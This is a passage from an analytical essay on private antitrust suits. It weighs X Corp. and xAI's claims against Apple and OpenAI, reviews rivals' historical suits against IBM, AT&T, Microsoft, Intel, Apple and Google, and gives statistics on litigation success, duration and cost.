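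ChatGPT was the leading chatbot well before Apple added it, so the deal cannot have created OpenAI's position. The plaintiffs can still win by proving that the deal helped OpenAI keep that position. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the government proved that the company had unlawfully protected a monopoly it already had.

The claim is weakest on exclusivity. Musk's companies inferred an exclusive deal because Apple had added one chatbot and turned others away. Apple replied that the companies had not identified any court that had accepted such a theory, and that the cases they cited all involved contracts that demanded exclusivity "expressly or in practice", according to MLex (2025). *Tampa Electric* allows a court to look past a contract's wording to its practical effect, as the court did in *ZF Meritor*, but in that case Eaton's rebates gave truck makers a financial reason to avoid its competitors.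 Musk's companies would need to find a similar incentive in OpenAI's contract, such as a benefit that Apple would lose by adding Grok. Without such an incentive, Apple made its own decision about how many chatbots to offer, which is outside section 1.

Even an exclusive contract has to close a substantial share of the market. The share here is the proportion of all chatbot prompts that people send through the iPhone's built-in features, since Grok can compete for the rest through its own app and website. No public figure exists, but a hypothetical example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that half of all prompts come from smartphones and that iPhones account for 65 percent of those. If one iPhone prompt in ten goes through Siri and the other built-in features, the contract affects:

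0.5 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 3.25 percent of all prompts

Courts usually look for a share of 30 or 40 percent. In this example, the share would be only 32.5 percent even if every iPhone owner used ChatGPT exclusively through Siri.

The plaintiffs have a good precedent on the power of defaults. In 2024 a federal judge held that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, even though users could change it in the settings. But those contracts covered about half of all US searches, which went to Google automatically. ChatGPT on the iPhone is optional, and Siri asks for permission before sending it a question.

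When Apple announced the feature, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who had not linked a ChatGPT account. If that is how it works, the lost-data theory is weaker still, because OpenAI can learn only from iPhone users who linked their accounts, many of whom probably used ChatGPT already. The plaintiffs' claim that a shortage of prompts was holding Grok back also fits awkwardly with their praise in the complaint for its "superior features".

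Musk's companies have a stronger argument on antitrust injury because, unlike the bowling centres in *Brunswick*, they complain of being shut out. The amount of damages is harder to prove. If iPhone users had been free to choose any chatbot in Siri, and 3 percent of them had chosen Grok, Grok would have gained about 0.1 percent of all prompts in the example above. To justify billions of dollars in damages, the plaintiffs would have to prove that Grok would have become far more popular without the deal.

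Musk's companies would have even more trouble proving an injury in the smartphone market, because neither makes phones. They would have to show that their super app threatens the iPhone, much as Netscape's browser threatened Windows. Apple's exit makes that part of the case less important, along with the complaints about the App Store, which OpenAI does not run. The remaining question is whether OpenAI unlawfully protected its lead in chatbots by signing a contract with Apple.

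In January 2026, after the suit began, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind Siri, on Google's Gemini. The agreement supports Apple's claim that it was always free to work with others. It also weakens the theory that OpenAI alone would benefit from the iPhone's users, and probably limits any damages to the period before Gemini arrived.

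But the agreement does not fully rebut the complaint. Gemini works underneath Apple's own assistant, while ChatGPT was a separate chatbot that people could call on by name, so a developer could still claim that Apple had shut it out of the separate chatbot role. Apple's choice of Google as its new partner also does little for small developers. An injunction against OpenAI's contract would now do less to open the iPhone to rivals, because Apple would still rely on Gemini.

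### The earlier claim about OpenAI's investors

Musk's other antitrust claims against OpenAI are part of a separate lawsuit in California. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and later left. He sued in federal court in 2024, mainly alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding charitable purpose by becoming a business. In November 2024 he added antitrust claims, made xAI a plaintiff and named Microsoft as a defendant.

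In one of those claims, Musk alleged that OpenAI, which had raised $6.6 billion the month before, had pressed its investors to promise not to fund competitors such as xAI. In principle, this is a better antitrust theory than the one about the iPhone. A frontier developer can't train models without billions of dollars, and a competitor that lost its funding because of such a promise would have a clear antitrust injury. If the investors had agreed among themselves to boycott OpenAI's competitors, a court might have condemned the agreement without weighing its benefits. If each had made a separate promise to OpenAI, the court would probably have applied the rule of reason and asked how much of the available capital the promises had tied up.

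The facts were less favourable to xAI's claim that OpenAI had barred investors from backing rivals. Altman denied it under oath. He said that investors who received OpenAI's confidential information would lose access to it if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. A court could easily accept that condition as a way to protect secrets. xAI also raised $6 billion in December 2024, weeks after making the claim. Nvidia, Fidelity and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in both companies' rounds, so at least some of OpenAI's investors still backed xAI.

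Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from imposing such conditions and pause its conversion into a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, ruling that he had not met the high standard for such an order. She offered him a fast trial over the conversion instead, and Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025) reported that she set it for spring 2026. She also put the antitrust claims on hold, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*.

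The jury therefore heard only the claims about the charity, and in May 2026 it found that Musk had brought them too late. Its verdict did not settle the antitrust claims. The claim about investors is unlikely to fail for the same reason, since Musk made it only a month after the funding round. Swift and Wilts reported that by July he was turning to the antitrust part of the case. No final ruling on the investor claim had been reported by early December 2026, more than two years after he first made it. An order against such conditions would probably have helped xAI most in early 2025, before it became part of SpaceX.

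### A plaintiff owned by SpaceX

SpaceX now owns both X Corp. and xAI, and its compute contract with Anthropic alone would pay for years of litigation. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 cases involving Musk or his companies in five years. A startup with a few million dollars could not have afforded the first five months of litigation in Fort Worth, let alone the depositions and expert reports that follow.

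Musk's companies also had less to fear from the companies they sued. They did not buy models or compute from OpenAI. They depended on Apple to distribute their apps, but Apple would have angered many iPhone owners by removing X. A small developer that gets most of its customers through the App Store would take a much greater risk by suing Apple.

Antitrust law does not require a plaintiff to be small. Grok is a minor competitor in chatbots, and if OpenAI had unlawfully shut it out, the harm to competition would be the same whoever owned it. But SpaceX's resources make the harm harder to prove. xAI has its own data centres, plenty of capital, and X, where Grok is the built-in chatbot. X already gave the plaintiffs a very large audience whose questions they could learn from. A jury might reasonably doubt that Grok trailed ChatGPT because of Siri. A developer without these advantages could argue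 more convincingly that it lacked users because Apple had kept it off the iPhone.

OpenAI has called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. The case seems to fit Baumol and Ordover's warning about companies that sue because they can't win customers, as does the request for a competitor's source code. But a bad motive would not defeat the claims. Courts treat a lawsuit as a sham only if no reasonable plaintiff could expect to win it, which is difficult to argue here because Pittman refused to dismiss the case.

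Other developers have gained little from the case so far. An injunction might have given all of them a chance to get onto the iPhone, but Apple left the case on secret terms, and any concession it made may benefit only Grok. To get the same access, a smaller company would have to sue Apple itself and would probably have to fight for many of the same documents. The European Union could regulate virtual assistants such as Siri directly but has not yet chosen to.

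## What rivals won from IBM, AT&T, Microsoft, Intel, Apple and Google

Rivals have sued dominant technology companies since the late 1960s. Some have won hundreds of millions of dollars, but far fewer have made the defendant treat competitors differently. The table lists the best-known suits. Its years run from the complaint to the final ruling or settlement, or to December 2026 for Epic Games' two suits, which remain open.

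| Suit | What the rival complained of | Filed | Outcome and sum | Years | The market by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Data v. IBM | Advertising computers that IBM had not yet built | December 1968 | Settled in January 1973 for roughly $100 million in payments and contracts, plus an IBM subsidiary | 4 | IBM had at least two-thirds of the computer market |
| Telex v. IBM | Price cuts and long leases aimed at makers of add-on equipment | January 1972 | $259.5 million award, reversed in January 1975 | 3 | IBM still dominant |
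| MCI v. AT&T | Refusing to connect MCI to local phone lines | March 1974 | $1.8 billion award in 1980, about $113 million after a retrial in 1985 | 11 | AT&T had given up its local companies |
| Litton v. AT&T | Making customers rent an extra device to use other companies' phone equipment | 1976 | $276.8 million judgment, upheld in 1983 | 7 | Regulators had already ended the requirement |
| AOL (Netscape) v. Microsoft | Keeping Netscape's browser away from users | January 2002 | Settled in May 2003 for $750 million | 1 | Microsoft had over 90 percent of browser use |
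| Sun v. Microsoft | Undermining the Java programming platform | March 2002 | Settled in April 2004 for $1.95 billion, of which $700 million was for antitrust | 2 | Java strong on servers, weak on Windows PCs |
| RealNetworks v. Microsoft | Building a media player into Windows | December 2003 | Settled in October 2005 for $761 million in cash and services | 2 | Apple led digital music |
| Novell v. Microsoft | Withdrawing Windows 95 features that WordPerfect relied on | November 2004 | Novell lost on appeal in September 2013 | 9 | Microsoft Office dominant; Novell had sold WordPerfect in 1996 |
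| AMD v. Intel | Rebates for buying little or nothing from AMD | June 2005 | Settled in November 2009 for $1.25 billion and limits on Intel's conduct | 4 | Intel still had most of the market |
| Epic Games v. Apple | Banning other app stores and payment systems | August 2020 | No damages; a narrow injunction in 2021 | 6 so far | Apps can link to outside payment, with no commission for now |
| Epic Games v. Google | Deals that kept phone makers and developers away from other app stores | August 2020 | No damages; a broad injunction in 2024 | 6 so far | Rival stores available inside Google Play since July 2026 |

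The table overrepresents successful suits because they become famous. Reason's *IBM* (1974) counted a dozen antitrust suits against IBM since 1968, and IBM went on to win most of those that judges decided. Epic Games, which sought no damages in either of its suits, is the only plaintiff in the table to have won a lasting court order about how the defendant runs its business.

### IBM: a private bargain and a lost award

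Control Data built some of the fastest computers of the 1960s. It complained that IBM announced powerful machines long before it could deliver them, so that customers would wait instead of buying from Control Data. The companies settled before trial. At the time of the settlement, Time magazine put IBM's share of the computer market at two-thirds or more and ranked Control Data fifth in the industry.

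As part of the deal, IBM sold Control Data its Service Bureau Corporation, which rented computing time to companies without a suitable machine, and agreed to stay out of that business for six years. The subsidiary was a distant forerunner of today's cloud companies, so this is the closest any suit in the table came to the structural separation that Narechania and Sitaraman propose for AI. But the business went to the plaintiff, and other computer makers gained little. Hagley, a business-history library in Delaware that holds papers from the case, notes that the subsidiary's employees could not return to IBM for six years, and that some of them tried to sue both companies over the restriction. Control Data also destroyed its database of IBM documents, which the Justice Department would have liked to use in its own case.

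Telex went to trial and did worse. It made disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's computers and cost less than IBM's own. In 1971 and 1972 IBM began offering lower prices to customers who signed longer leases, which made them less likely to switch. The trial judge treated equipment that plugs into IBM's computers as a separate market, which IBM clearly dominated. Norgaard (1976), in *Monopolization of Computer Peripheral Equipment*, ranked Telex's award among the largest in American litigation history.

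The Tenth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision sixteen months later in *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1975). The judges reasoned that companies making drives for other computers could adapt them to IBM's machines fairly easily, so those companies belonged in the market. IBM's share of this wider market was too small to prove a monopoly. The judges also regarded IBM's new prices, which still earned a reasonable profit, as ordinary competition.

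Telex was left worse off than if it had never sued, because it owed IBM about $18.5 million on a counterclaim over stolen trade secrets, enough to threaten its survival. The two companies then agreed to drop their claims against each other. Subspace's proposed market, limited to services that speed up traffic on Amazon's cloud, has a weakness similar to that of Telex's. If companies that serve other clouds could easily adapt their products to Amazon's, a court may include them in the market.

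### AT&T: damages that shrank and a company that broke up

MCI wanted to sell long-distance service, but AT&T owned most of the local phone lines that MCI needed to reach its customers and refused to make some of the connections. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), a jury accepted ten of MCI's fifteen charges in 1980 and awarded it $600 million, which the judge tripled to $1.8 billion.

The appeals court upheld part of the verdict but ordered a new trial on damages, because MCI had estimated its total lost profits without separating losses caused by unlawful acts from losses caused by lawful competition (Cudahy, 1983, *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*). Some of the acts in MCI's complaint turned out to be lawful, so nobody could tell how much of the $600 million came from the unlawful ones.

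MCI asked the second jury for $5.8 billion. AT&T now admitted that it owed between $7.5 million and $36.4 million. The Los Angeles Times' *MCI’s Damage Award Only $37.7 Million in AT&T Antitrust Case* reported that the jury awarded $37.7 million, about one-sixteenth of the first jury's figure. An AI developer that could not get enough chips because of an exclusive contract would face the same problem in proving damages. It would have to separate the customers it lost for lack of chips from those who left because another company's model was better.

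Cudahy's opinion is also the usual source for the essential facilities doctrine, which rivals' lawyers often mention when arguing about AI data centres. Under this doctrine, a monopolist must share a facility it controls if competitors can't reasonably build their own, it has refused them access, and sharing is feasible. MCI could not reasonably have wired every American home a second time, but a frontier-scale data centre is easier to duplicate, as SpaceX has shown. The Supreme Court also wrote in *Trinko* that it had never recognised the doctrine, so a plaintiff today would be unwise to rely on it alone.

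AT&T settled the Justice Department's case by agreeing to give up its local phone companies, which it did in 1984. Hagley's *Taking on AT&T* credits MCI's success with helping to make this possible. MCI had sued eight months before the government and won its verdict in 1980, shortly before the government's trial began. The verdict probably added to the pressure on AT&T, though the department had plenty of evidence of its own. The break-up did far more than MCI's $113 million to open the market, because the separated local companies no longer had a reason to favour AT&T's long-distance service. AT&T took about 90 percent of long-distance revenue in 1984 and a little over half ten years later.

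Litton, which sold telephone equipment to businesses, collected more than twice as much as MCI. AT&T had told customers who bought other companies' equipment that they must also rent a device from AT&T, supposedly to protect the network. Judge Conner entered judgment after what he called "years of pretrial proceedings and a five-month jury trial," and the Second Circuit upheld it in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983). By then the Federal Communications Commission had opened the market by replacing the requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

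### Microsoft: payments after the government had won

The rivals who sued Microsoft in the 2000s had an advantage over the earlier plaintiffs because the government had already proved that Microsoft broke the law.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Windows ran on more than 95 percent of computers with Intel-compatible processors. Programmers wrote mainly for Windows because it had the most users, and users stayed with Windows because it had the most programs. Netscape's browser and Sun's Java threatened this advantage because both worked on many operating systems. Programmers might eventually write for them instead of for Windows, and users could then choose any operating system they liked.

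Microsoft set out to prevent this. In its 2001 decision, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly by several means, including these:

- Its licences stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer from the desktop or promoting other browsers there.
- It gave internet access providers, including 14 of the 15 largest in North America, a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer and limiting how many copies of Netscape's browser they shipped.
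- It threatened to stop developing its Office software for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser.
- It gave Java programmers tools that produced programs tied to Windows, and misled them about it.

Microsoft argued that nobody had proved the browser or Java would ever have become a real alternative to Windows. The court required only that both were plausible threats when Microsoft acted, and that Microsoft's conduct looked capable of helping it keep its monopoly. Otherwise a monopolist could escape liability by crushing competitors while they were still small. A young AI company with a promising product and few users would cite this reasoning. But the court was considering an order to change Microsoft's conduct, and a plaintiff seeking damages must still show what it would have earned.

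The trial judge had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. The appeals court threw out that order, and in November 2001 the Justice Department settled for rules on conduct instead. The rules let computer makers hide Internet Explorer and feature other browsers, and required Microsoft to share some technical information with competitors. The last of these rules expired in 2011.

AOL, which had bought Netscape in 1999, sued seven months after the appeals court's decision and settled sixteen months later. It received the $750 million and a free seven-year licence to use Internet Explorer, the browser that had displaced Netscape's. Within two months AOL had laid off most of Netscape's remaining browser staff. Competition returned in late 2004 with Firefox, which volunteers and a small foundation had built from code that Netscape gave away in 1998. The government's rules may have helped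 Firefox a little, since Microsoft could no longer punish a computer maker for installing it, but AOL's settlement did not help it.

Microsoft's other settlements followed the same pattern. RealNetworks, which made a media player, received part of its $761 million as payments and services for its music and games businesses. Most of Sun's $1.95 billion was for patents and licences. Novell received $536 million over its networking software without filing a suit. IBM, which had once sold a competing operating system, collected $775 million in 2005. Microsoft paid these five companies about $3.5 billion, counting only the antitrust part of Sun's deal. None of the deals required Microsoft to open Windows further to competitors in general.

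Novell also sued Microsoft over WordPerfect, its word processor, and won nothing. In 1994 Microsoft showed outside programmers some features of the forthcoming Windows 95, then decided not to support them for outside programs. Novell had built its new version of WordPerfect around these features and had to rework it, which delayed the release by months. The jury deadlocked in 2011, and the trial judge then ruled for Microsoft. In 2013 an appeals court upheld that ruling in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice.

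Gorsuch treated the claim as a refusal to deal. Under *Aspen Skiing*, Novell had to show that Microsoft gave up short-term profit in a way that made sense only because it would harm competition. Novell argued that Microsoft had given up some Windows sales, but Gorsuch looked at the profits of the whole company, and the evidence suggested that Microsoft expected Office to gain more than Windows lost. Under this approach, a developer whose supply a hyperscaler had cut off would find it very hard to win. The hyperscaler's cloud division might lose a good customer, but if its own model gained more than the cloud lost, the refusal would look like ordinary profit-seeking.

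### Asking for an order before trial

Netscape's browser had lost nearly all its users long before AOL collected any money. Sun asked the court to act before a verdict. It argued that Microsoft had illegally damaged Java and was about to do further harm by shipping its competing platform, .NET, with every copy of Windows. Sun said a verdict in its favor would come too late if programmers had already committed to .NET. In December 2002, nine months after the complaint, Judge Frederick Motz ordered Microsoft to include Sun's version of Java in Windows while the case continued. He thought it unfair to make Sun compete from a position weakened by Microsoft's illegal conduct.

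The order never took effect. An appeals court suspended it within weeks and overturned it in June 2003, for two main reasons. First, an order before trial requires an immediate threat, and Motz had found a serious risk that the market would tip to .NET, but not that this was about to happen. Second, Sun feared losing a new market for platforms like Java and .NET, while the government had proved that Microsoft protected its monopoly in a different market, operating systems. The judges were especially cautious because the order would have made Microsoft do something new, and orders before trial normally preserve existing conditions. Sun settled less than a year later.

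MCI had a similar experience. At the end of 1973 it persuaded a federal judge in Philadelphia to order AT&T to make the disputed connections, but an appeals court set the order aside in April 1974 because it thought the Federal Communications Commission should decide first. AT&T began disconnecting MCI's customers. Within days of the appeals court's decision, the commission ordered AT&T to reconnect them.

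Epic Games did better in August 2020, winning part of what it wanted. Apple had removed Fortnite from the App Store and threatened to cut off Epic's access to its developer tools, which would also have harmed the many other companies that build games with Epic's Unreal Engine. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case against OpenAI, stopped Apple from cutting off the tools. She refused to make Apple restore Fortnite, because Epic had caused the removal by deliberately breaking Apple's rules.

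These rulings suggest that early relief is realistic for a developer that is about to lose compute it already uses, particularly if its own customers would suffer. A developer that asks a court to put its chatbot on the iPhone, or to give it chips it has never had, would be closer to Sun's position.

### Intel: money and a promise

AMD alleged in its suit that Intel gave computer makers rebates that depended on their buying nearly all their processors from Intel. A small competitor could not simply offer a lower price. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors, and Intel charges $100 each but takes 10 percent off if the maker buys all of them from Intel. The maker would pay Intel $9,000 for all 100, or the same $9,000 for 90 without the discount, so AMD would have to give away the other 10 to match Intel's offer.

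| | All 100 from Intel | 90 from Intel, 10 from AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Price per Intel processor | $90 | $100 |
| Paid to Intel | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The maker pays Intel $9,000 either way, so AMD would have to give away its ten processors. A cloud discount would have the same effect if a customer lost it on its entire bill by moving a small part of its work elsewhere.

Intel and AMD settled five months before trial, after the case had generated 200 million pages of evidence and 2,200 depositions, according to eWeek. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, denied wrongdoing and said the company wanted to avoid the risk of treble damages, according to Channel Insider's *Intel to Ante Up $1.25 Billion to Settle Suits with AMD*. Under the main terms, according to JURIST's *Intel settles antitrust dispute with rival AMD for $1.25 billion* (2009), AMD dropped three suits, the two companies licensed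 each other's patents, and Intel promised to follow a set of business practices. In particular, Intel agreed not to pay customers to buy only from it or to delay products that used AMD's processors.

The promise may have changed little. Intel (2009) told investors that the settlement was a compromise and conceded no wrongdoing. *Intel to pay AMD $1.25 billion in antitrust settlement*, a news report from the time, quotes Intel's chief administrative officer, Andy Bryant, who said the contract changed nothing about Intel's pricing because Intel had never done what AMD alleged. He added that Intel had changed some pricing practices because of the case in which the European Commission had fined it €1.06 billion six months earlier. Bryant had equal reason to play down both cases, so the contrast suggests that the European one affected Intel's pricing more.

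Regulators in Japan and South Korea had also ruled against Intel before the settlement, and AMD's chief executive thanked regulators around the world when he announced it. AMD then withdrew its complaints to them (Robertson, 2009, *Intel Settles AMD Dispute for $1.25 Bil., Faces Charges*). The Federal Trade Commission still sued Intel a month after the settlement and in 2010 obtained a broader order, which also protected makers of graphics chips.

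AMD gained a good deal from the settlement, which also ended a patent dispute with Intel. AMD had recently spun off its factories into a separate company, Globalfoundries, and Intel had claimed that this breached an earlier patent licence. But AMD's share of the server processor market kept shrinking after the settlement and was below 1 percent by 2017, even though Intel's promise was still in force. AMD recovered only after it launched a much better design that year. The $1.25 billion may have helped it survive until then.

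### Epic Games against Apple

Apple and Google took up to 30 percent of what customers spent inside apps. In August 2020 Epic Games knowingly broke both companies' rules by adding its own payment option to Fortnite. Both companies removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued them the same day.

Epic lost nearly all of its case against Apple. It argued that distributing apps on iPhones was a market in which Apple had no competitors. After a 2021 trial without a jury, Judge Gonzalez Rogers instead defined the market as mobile game transactions, where Apple had a little over half of sales, and found that Epic had not proved a monopoly. She also ordered Epic to pay Apple more than $3.6 million for breaking its developer contract.

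The exception was a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Apple had forbidden developers to tell customers inside an app that they could pay less elsewhere. The judge ordered Apple to allow buttons and links to other ways of paying. Apple's *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026) emphasizes that she called this remedy "narrow". The state law can cover conduct that does not violate federal antitrust law, but it does not provide for damages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a rival that mainly wants a contract term removed could use the same law against them.

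The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases made within seven days after a customer followed one. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple took $3. If the customer followed a link instead, Apple took $2.70 and the developer still had to pay a card processor perhaps 30 cents, so hardly any developer had a reason to use the links.

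On April 30, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court, relying partly on internal documents that contradicted its explanations, and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. In December 2025, the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but sided partly with Apple on the penalty, and told the judge to work out what commission Apple may charge (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025).

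Apple proposed 15 percent for most apps, 10 percent for subscription renewals and certain partners, and 5 percent for small businesses, while Epic argued that Apple's own figures did not justify any commission. No rate was in place by mid-November 2026, so developers still paid no commission (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026). Apple had until December 8 to hand over a sample of documents it had withheld (Levytam, *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*, 2026).

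On January 11, 2027, the Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that did not mention the conduct. The 2021 order did not mention commissions. In *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*, Crowell & Moring expects the decision to matter for other antitrust cases with long and detailed injunctions. If Apple wins, rivals will have to foresee every way a defendant might get around an order. That would be particularly difficult in AI, where the usual ways of selling models change from year to year.

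### Epic Games against Google

Epic won its case against Google even though Google was more open than Apple. Android users could already install apps from other stores, while iPhone users in the United States could not. But Google licensed Android to other phone makers and had to keep them loyal, so it shared revenue with some that agreed not to install competing app stores. It also offered large game developers payments and other benefits that discouraged them from launching their own stores. Apple makes its own phones and needed no such deals.

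The jury found unanimously in December 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps and the billing services inside them. Courthouse News reports that the other plaintiffs had already settled, the states and consumers in September 2023 and Match Group, which owns Tinder, on October 31, days before the trial. Judge James Donato issued his injunction in October 2024, and the appeals court upheld both the verdict and the injunction in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025).

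AI companies differ in a similar way. A company that has always sold its model only through its own app resembles Apple, and a rival will struggle to find an agreement to challenge. A hyperscaler that runs an open catalogue of models, then pays its partners to keep a competitor out, would be in Google's position.

Donato's order stopped Google from paying for exclusivity and required it to let developers use other billing systems. It went much further than the Apple order by also requiring Google to carry competing app stores inside Google Play and give them access to its full catalogue of apps. A new store normally fails because it has few apps, so few people install it, which gives developers little reason to join. Access to the catalogue breaks that cycle, just as access to a dominant company's data might help a new AI developer.

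In November 2025 Epic tried to give up part of what it had won by proposing a settlement with Google that would have replaced the requirement to carry other stores. The two companies revised the proposal in March 2026. In *A new era for choice and openness*, Google promised lower fees, more billing options and an easier installation process for stores that registered with it. The companies had also agreed on a separate $800 million partnership. According to Tsai's *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (2026), Nancy Rose, an MIT economist who analysed the proposal for the court, doubted that it would help competing stores overcome Google Play's head start in time.

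In July 2026, Google and Epic withdrew their request to change the injunction, a day before they were due to defend it in court. MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026) reports that their settlement still stands. Without Donato's resistance, the two companies' agreement would probably have eliminated the strongest remedy that any rival in the table has won.

Since July 22, 2026, competing app stores have been able to appear inside Google Play in the United States. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* that Google charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews, and that the new stores automatically receive developers' apps unless the developers opt out. The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, guessed that the big developers would opt out, possibly except for games. If he is right,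 the new stores will offer many apps but lack the ones most people want.

Three weeks after the change, Donato held a hearing to check Google's compliance. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps", the results included Walmart but no competing app stores. Users who did find one had to tap a "View" button before they could install it. Donato called the extra steps "anticompetitive friction", according to *Google ordered to remove scary warnings when installing third-party app stores* (Siddiqui, 2026), and gave Google a week to fix these problems. Apple's commission and Google's extra button are both reasons an order needs a judge willing to keep supervising it for years.

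Google's March 2026 plan cut its standard share of in-app purchases from 30 percent to 20 percent, with another 5 percent charged to developers that use Google's own billing. Google presented the cut as a worldwide change to its business model, but announced it on the same day as the revised settlement. Some of the gains may be temporary. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Google allows external payments following upheld injunction*, the billing rules Google adopted to comply with the US order run only until November 1, 2027, seven years after Epic sued.

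### How often the government went first

The US government had already sued the same company when the rival filed in six of the eleven cases: Telex's, Litton's and all four against Microsoft. Only the plaintiffs against Microsoft could build on a violation that the government had already proved, because its cases against IBM and AT&T were still undecided when Telex and Litton sued. The Justice Department dropped the IBM case in 1982. AMD's suit is harder to classify because Japan's competition authority had acted against Intel three months earlier, but the Federal Trade Commission did not sue until after AMD had settled.

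Control Data sued IBM, MCI sued AT&T, and Epic sued Apple and Google before any US agency did, and government suits followed in all four cases. The Justice Department sued IBM a month after Control Data did, and AT&T eight months after MCI did. A large group of states sued Google over its app store in July 2021, and the Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024. The rivals' suits did not necessarily cause the government suits. For example, the department had been investigating IBM for some time before Control Data sued.

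These four suits changed more than the others. They led to IBM's exit from a line of business, Epic's two injunctions and, with a great deal of help from the Justice Department, the break-up of AT&T. The suits that followed a government case produced money or nothing. With only eleven cases, this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that once the government has obtained its own remedy, a later plaintiff has less conduct left to change and asks mainly for compensation.

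No US agency appears to have sued a company over exclusive deals for frontier AI compute, so a cloud company or developer that challenged one in court today would be acting before the government, as MCI and Epic did. It would have to prove the whole violation without the help of findings from a government case.

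## Whether a suit can pay and finish in time

A rival that sues before any government has acted must pay to prove the whole case. Whether suing makes financial sense depends on how much the rival lost, how likely it is to win, what the case costs each year and how long the case takes.

### The odds

Michael Carrier's counts give the bleakest answer. Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, updated an earlier review of all 495 rule-of-reason cases from 1977 to 1999. In the following decade, 97 percent of cases failed at the first step of the test, where the plaintiff must show that the practice substantially harms competition. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, add figures up to 2021 and show how rarely courts get as far as weighing a practice's harm against its benefits:

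| Period | Cases | Cases in which the court weighed harm against benefit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1977 to February 1999 | 495 | 20 (4.0%) |
| February 1999 to May 2009 | 222 | 5 (2.3%) |
| May 2009 to February 2021 | 180 | 1 (0.6%) |

A hyperscaler's best justification for an exclusive contract is that it needed a guaranteed tenant before it could build. That argument would seldom decide a case, because the rival is more likely to lose earlier, on how the market is defined or how much of it the contract closes off.

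Carrier counted only cases that ended in a judgment, and most don't. Connor and Lande (2015) observe that almost every successful antitrust damages action settles, and cite an estimate that 70 to 88 percent of all antitrust cases do. In the year to September 2025, federal district courts closed 607 antitrust cases brought by someone other than the federal government, and six of them reached trial (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, 2025).

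Defendants win about twice as often as plaintiffs when a judge or jury rules on the merits, according to Lex Machina's *2024 Antitrust Litigation Report*, which covers cases from 2021 to 2023. They win most often on the pleadings, before discovery, commonly because the plaintiff has not adequately alleged an antitrust injury. Anna Rathbun, a defence lawyer who discussed the figures for Lex Machina, said plaintiffs often fix these problems in a second complaint and continue. An early dismissal, like the one Subspace received, may therefore delay a rival by a year without ending its case.

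The Georgetown study, which covers 2,350 cases from 1973 to 1983 and was also used by Snyder and Kauper, is still the fullest source on private suits. Lancieri reports that 25.4 percent of the cases involved a refusal to deal and 21.1 percent involved tying or exclusive dealing, though a case could include several claims. These are the claims an AI rival would be most likely to bring. Private suits now mostly concern collusion, and Lancieri cites an estimate of only twenty to thirty private monopolisation cases a year since the 1990s. A rival suing a hyperscaler would therefore have fewer recent cases to follow than a similar plaintiff had in 1980.

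The total number of antitrust cases has also fallen. Private parties filed 1,611 in 1977, according to figures published by the Cato Institute. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit* (2025) shows 346 antitrust filings of all kinds in the 2022 fiscal year, 800 in 2024 and 591 in 2025. The number rose to 784 in the year to June 2026, but one large cartel can produce hundreds of customer suits, so the rise is weak evidence that rivals are suing more.

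### Time and cost

U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) gives the median time from filing to trial for all civil cases that reached one. In the year to June 2026 it was 33.7 months nationally. Some courts where an AI rival might sue were faster:

| Federal court | Companies based there | Median months to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Western Washington | Amazon, Microsoft | 28.4 |
| Northern California | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | 29.9 |
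| Southern New York | None of these | 38.4 |
| Washington, D.C. | None of these | 66.4 |

These figures can change quickly. In Northern California the median was 48.9 months two years earlier. Antitrust cases are also more complicated than most. In Lex Machina's sample, the median time to reach summary judgment was 875 days, and the median time to reach trial was more than 1,000 days. An appeal took another 342 days. A rival that wins at trial and on appeal should therefore expect to wait nearly four years, and longer if the appeals court orders a new trial, as it did for MCI. Customers' class actions take even longer. The *2025 Antitrust Annual Report* (2025) found that most that settled between 2009 and 2025 took five to seven years to receive final approval.

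The cost of antitrust suits varies widely. The Cato Institute quotes an estimate by Steven Salop and Lawrence White, the economists who analysed the Georgetown cases, that the average case cost $200,000 to $250,000, or roughly $650,000 to $800,000 in today's money. That average includes small cases and cases that ended quickly. In January 2024, after less than three and a half years of litigation, Apple asked a court to make Epic Games pay more than $73 million towards Apple's legal bill.

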